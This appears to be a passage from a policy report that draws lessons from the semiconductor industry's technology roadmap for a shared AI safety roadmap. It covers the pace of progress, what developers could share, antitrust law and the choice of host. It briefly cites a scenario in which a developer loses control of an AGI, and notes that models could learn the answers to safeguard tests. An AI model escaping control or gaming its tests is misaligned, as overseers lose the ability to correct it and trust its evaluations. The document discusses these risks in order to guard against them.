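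The 1992 and 1994 editions both assumed three-year generations, so companies were beating the published dates rather than following them. The roadmap did not adopt the two-year interval until its 1997 edition. Jorgenson (2001) attributes the change to stronger competition. At the National Academies symposium, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, a US delegate to the roadmap's international committee, called the faster cycle "purely competitive", though he thought the roadmap might have helped by putting "a stake in the ground" for companies to try to beat. His answer is more convincing because he had helped to run the roadmap and had reason to give it credit.

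The switch to deep ultraviolet light for printing circuits also turned out to be easier than expected, according to Randall Isaac of IBM in the National Research Council's *Economic Growth and Semiconductor Productivity* (2004). Part of the faster pace may even predate the roadmap. The AAAS's *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier* notes that logic chips were already doubling their transistors every two years in 1992.

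Estimates of when the two-year cycle began range from 1993 to 1998. A 1993 start would nearly rule out the roadmap as the cause, because the industry association distributed the first edition only that year and Doering estimates that the research for a new generation takes at least about two years. A 1998 start would leave plenty of time for the roadmap to have had an effect.

Intel relied on other companies for its materials and equipment, and *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Gordon Moore and his closest associates established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation. In one clear case, the roadmap also changed a decision. The 1992 edition concluded that the industry's investment was unbalanced between manufacturing and areas such as design, testing and packaging, and Sematech's board then ordered work on those areas to begin in 1993.

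Competition probably motivated the faster cycle, and the roadmap made it easier by getting many suppliers ready at the same time. Schaller (2001), in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, similarly treats the roadmap as one important part of a broader arrangement. Flamm gives the roadmap more credit, but he had helped shape US policy on Sematech as a government official. Kyu concludes that cause and effect are "difficult to demonstrate".

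The difference in pace matters a great deal over time. If each generation halves the cost of a transistor, the yearly fall in cost is

1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 21 percent with three-year generations

1 − 0.5^(1/2) ≈ 29 percent with two-year generations

After twelve years, a transistor costs a sixteenth of its original price in the first case and a sixty-fourth in the second. Even so, Flamm estimates that cheaper manufacturing accounted for only about half of the fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices, and that the faster cycle accounted for a sixth to a third of that half. The faster cycle's share was therefore 8 to 17 percent of the total fall, and the roadmap caused only some of that share.

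### Targets that come true because people believe them

Flamm suggested at the symposium that Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, might have "happened because everyone believed it was going to happen". Each company kept to the schedule because it expected its rivals to do so.

A slower schedule doesn't work the same way. The 2001 edition of the roadmap forecast a return to three-year generations, but the two-year ones continued. Flamm describes repeated calls to slow down, since the fast cycle was expensive and hurt profits. The calls failed because a company gains no advantage by slowing down if its rivals do too, and may lose badly if they don't. Anthropic described the same collective-action problem when it dropped its promise to pause.

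A shared AI roadmap couldn't slow anyone down by publishing late dates for dangerous capabilities, but early dates might give companies that are behind a target. The effect could be small, because AI developers already have public trend lines and benchmarks to compete on. A list of the technical bottlenecks in building more capable models would be more dangerous, because the chip roadmap probably helped by pointing suppliers to the problems that mattered most. Anthropic removed details of bottlenecks, among other things, from METR's assessment.

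The same effect would be welcome for safety measures. If every developer and supplier believed that its rivals would reach a certain level of security by 2028, more of them would probably try to reach it by then. A published list of unsolved safety problems could also attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else. Some of that work would speed up capabilities or releases too. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a company waiting at a deployment gate can launch sooner once it has a better filter.

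### Evidence from other roadmaps

Other industries have produced many roadmaps but little evidence of how well they work. Phaal cites a survey that found more than 2,000 public roadmaps. The Dutch economics ministry paid for a 2003 study of the effectiveness of 78 multi-company roadmapping initiatives, mainly in Europe, the United States, Canada and Japan.

Phaal summarises the study's findings as a list of good practices. A roadmap is easier to start within an existing organisation, such as an industry association. Participants need a sense of urgency, and decision-makers should be involved throughout. The organisers should also monitor whether anyone uses the roadmap and what effect it has. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how often the 78 initiatives changed what companies did, or whether similar industries without a roadmap did any worse.

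Phaal also describes a packaging company whose research laboratory was at risk of closure because the business units weren't using its inventions. Staff from both sides agreed on priorities in roadmapping workshops and compared them with existing projects. The company then moved money to fill the gaps, though Phaal gives no figures for sales or profits. Vecchiato examines how roadmapping affected the performance of Pirelli, the tyre maker, but a study of one company can't show how it would have done without a roadmap. In a later paper, Phaal and his colleagues said there was little research or evidence on whether roadmap charts are effective, and they set up an experiment with a Swedish company to test one format.

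Kyu's study can at least be used to check the chip roadmap's accuracy. The table shows the target that successive editions set for the area of a memory cell in 2013.

| Edition | Target for 2013, in square microns |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.0041 |
| 2003, 2005 and 2007 | 0.0061 |
| 2009 | 0.0038 |
| 2011 | 0.0031 |
| 2013 | 0.0047 |

The forecast made twelve years earlier was within about 13 percent of the final figure, while the one made two years earlier was off by a third. The 2001 figure was a red cell, and the industry found a solution by 2007. Kyu estimates that breakthroughs typically took 12 to 15 years to get from the start of research to mass production, so the roadmap's early warning to researchers mattered. AI developers are unlikely to have that long.

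The case for a shared AI safety roadmap therefore rests more on plausible reasoning than on measured results. But a roadmap would cost very little compared with training a frontier model, so weak evidence may be enough to justify trying one, provided it doesn't make the hazards arrive sooner.

### What AI developers could share

GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) was an early attempt at a roadmap for the whole field. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. GoodAI, a research company in Prague, followed an imaginary developer through three scenarios:

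- The developer wins the race, releases AGI before testing it properly and loses control of it. If the system improves itself slowly enough, companies may still have time to form a safety consortium and regain control.
- Developers take safety seriously but keep most of their research private. They then either begin to cooperate or continue in secret.
- Simpler AI gradually develops into AGI, and companies that have cooperated on the safety of the simpler systems have had time to build trust.

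GoodAI used colours to mark how good each outcome would be, whereas the chipmakers used them to mark whether a solution was known. Its chart has no dated targets or technical requirements, so it is closer to a set of scenarios than a technology roadmap. Its most practical idea is that rivals could start with low-stakes safety issues and work up to closer cooperation. GoodAI conceded that finding the right incentives to cooperate was still one of the biggest challenges.

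The chipmakers' rule for what to share would not work for AI. They shared plans for products at least two generations away, which meant about six years. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so two generations ahead may be next year's product. AI developers would have to decide what to share by subject instead. One possible division is:

| Information | Who should get it | Reason |
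|---|---|---|
| Definitions of hazards and thresholds | Everyone | Makes policies comparable and exposes gaps, such as Anthropic's missing threshold for cyberattacks |
| Security requirements and lead times | Everyone, without design details | Lets suppliers build for the whole industry |
| Methods for testing safeguards | Developers and government testers | Details could help attackers, and models could learn the answers |
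| New jailbreaks and incidents | Developers and government testers, within days | A trick that works on one model may work on others |
| Forecast dates for capabilities | A trusted host | Planners need them, but they could intensify the race |
| Training methods, bottlenecks and computing plans | Nobody outside the company, except auditors | They would help rivals catch up |

Lead times may be the most useful information that developers don't yet share. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is almost the only public record of them, and a few more records like it would improve everyone's schedules without revealing anything about future models.

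### Competition law and the choice of host

Antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrict competition, could easily have caused problems for the chipmakers. Flamm points out that authorities might normally be suspicious of rivals who coordinate the timing of new technology. But a 1984 US law gave limited protection to registered research consortia such as Sematech. It requires courts to weigh a project's benefits against any harm to competition, and consortium members who lose a case don't have to pay the usual triple damages.

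AI developers could probably register joint research on tests or security in the same way. But the 1984 law doesn't protect agreements about selling products, so a joint promise to hold back models until a safeguard was ready would be legally riskier. Congress could reduce that risk by passing a law that allowed or required such promises.

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious even of cooperation on safety. The US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using such cooperation to suppress competition in pollution controls. AI developers could misuse a shared roadmap in the same way, by treating its targets as an agreement that nobody will do better. To prevent this, the roadmap should set minimum standards and leave companies free to exceed them.

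The Frontier Model Forum, a safety non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would be the closest equivalent to the chipmakers' association. It fits the Dutch study's advice to use an existing organisation and let industry own the roadmap. But that advice assumes the industry wants the result, and companies that would have to delay their own products may prefer easy targets.

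Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute are more independent of the companies, and some already test unreleased models. But governments may themselves want faster development. The US Defense Department paid half of Sematech's early costs because it wanted American chipmakers to catch up with Japan, and a government that sees AI as a national race could likewise use a shared roadmap to speed up development.

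Splitting the job would help. The Forum could run the technical working groups, while a government institute or an independent evaluator held the confidential forecasts and decided what to publish. Companies could ask for redactions, but the institute or evaluator would make the final decision and give a general reason for each redaction. For METR's assessment, Anthropic decided what to redact, so outsiders have to trust that its reasons were good.

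### Safety targets without capability dates

One way to avoid encouraging a race is to publish the safety targets and keep the capability dates private. Leaving out the dates is not enough, because anyone who knows a safety measure's latest start date, lead time and margin can add them up to get the date of the threshold. The host would have to keep at least one of the three private, and the margin is the best choice because suppliers can do their work without it.

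Withholding capability dates makes planning harder for outsiders. In the earlier scheduling example, a company expected a threshold in 18 months, with a standard deviation of 8, and a safety measure took 14 months, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose that an outside supplier has the same central estimate but is twice as uncertain about the threshold because it can't see the company's forecast. The standard deviation of the supplier's slack is then

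√(16² + 5²) ≈ 16.8 months

compared with 9.4 for the company. The next table also includes a pessimistic case, in which publishing the dates speeds up AI progress by a factor of 1.5. That would be the effect on chips if the roadmap had caused the whole move from three years to two.

| Case | Chance of being late if work starts today | How long ago work should have started for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
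| Company, dates private | 34% | 11.5 months |
| Supplier, dates private | 41% | 24 months |
| Either, dates published, same pace | 34% | 11.5 months |
| Either, dates published, 1.5 times the pace | 61% | 14 months |

The company gains nothing by publishing its own forecast and loses a lot if progress speeds up. The supplier gains about a year if the pace stays the same. If the pace increases, a supplier just starting now is worse off, but one that plans far enough ahead to meet the 5 percent standard still gains ten months.

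Suppliers with long lead times, such as chip designers and builders of secure data centres, need dates most. There are few of them, so the roadmap's host could give them the forecasts in confidence and publish only the targets.

Outsiders still couldn't tell whether the targets were early enough. The host could help by marking each safety measure as early, tight or late without giving the forecast behind it. If a measure due in July 2027 is marked as late, rivals can infer that somebody expects the threshold before then. That small disclosure seems reasonable if it lets the public know that a safety measure is behind schedule.

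### The minority report

A shared roadmap can also lead a whole industry to make the same mistake. At the National Academies symposium, the economist David Mowery warned that consensus may suppress less orthodox alternatives, and that companies can lose money by taking the dates too literally. Some equipment makers had used the roadmap to time their move to larger, 300-millimetre silicon wafers, and paid to develop the new machines before chipmakers were ready to buy them. For AI safety, developing tools too early is better than developing them too late, but suppliers will avoid being early unless somebody pays them until buyers are ready.

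Consensus also favours whatever assumption people started with. According to the National Academies, many experts doubted in 1994 that the chip industry could keep up its pace for another fifteen years. They couldn't agree on a slower rate, so the committee kept the old one. In early 2026, several well-informed forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. A roadmap based on their average forecast would have set its safety dates too late.

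Motorola's answer was its minority report, which Phaal cites as an example of how planners in a healthy process challenge their own conclusions. In an AI roadmap, the minority report should cover timing and hazards as well as ideas. Its writers might argue that AI systems will reach a threshold a year earlier than the main forecast, that a favoured safety measure won't work, or that the roadmap omits a hazard.

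For a minority report to work, the majority must not be able to edit it, and its authors may need to stay anonymous if they disagree with their own employers. The roadmap's host should also have to respond. If the minority's date is credible, planners could start the measures with the longest lead times as though it were correct, and schedule a review of that decision. Each new edition could compare the old minority and majority forecasts with what happened, so readers would learn which dissenters to take seriously.
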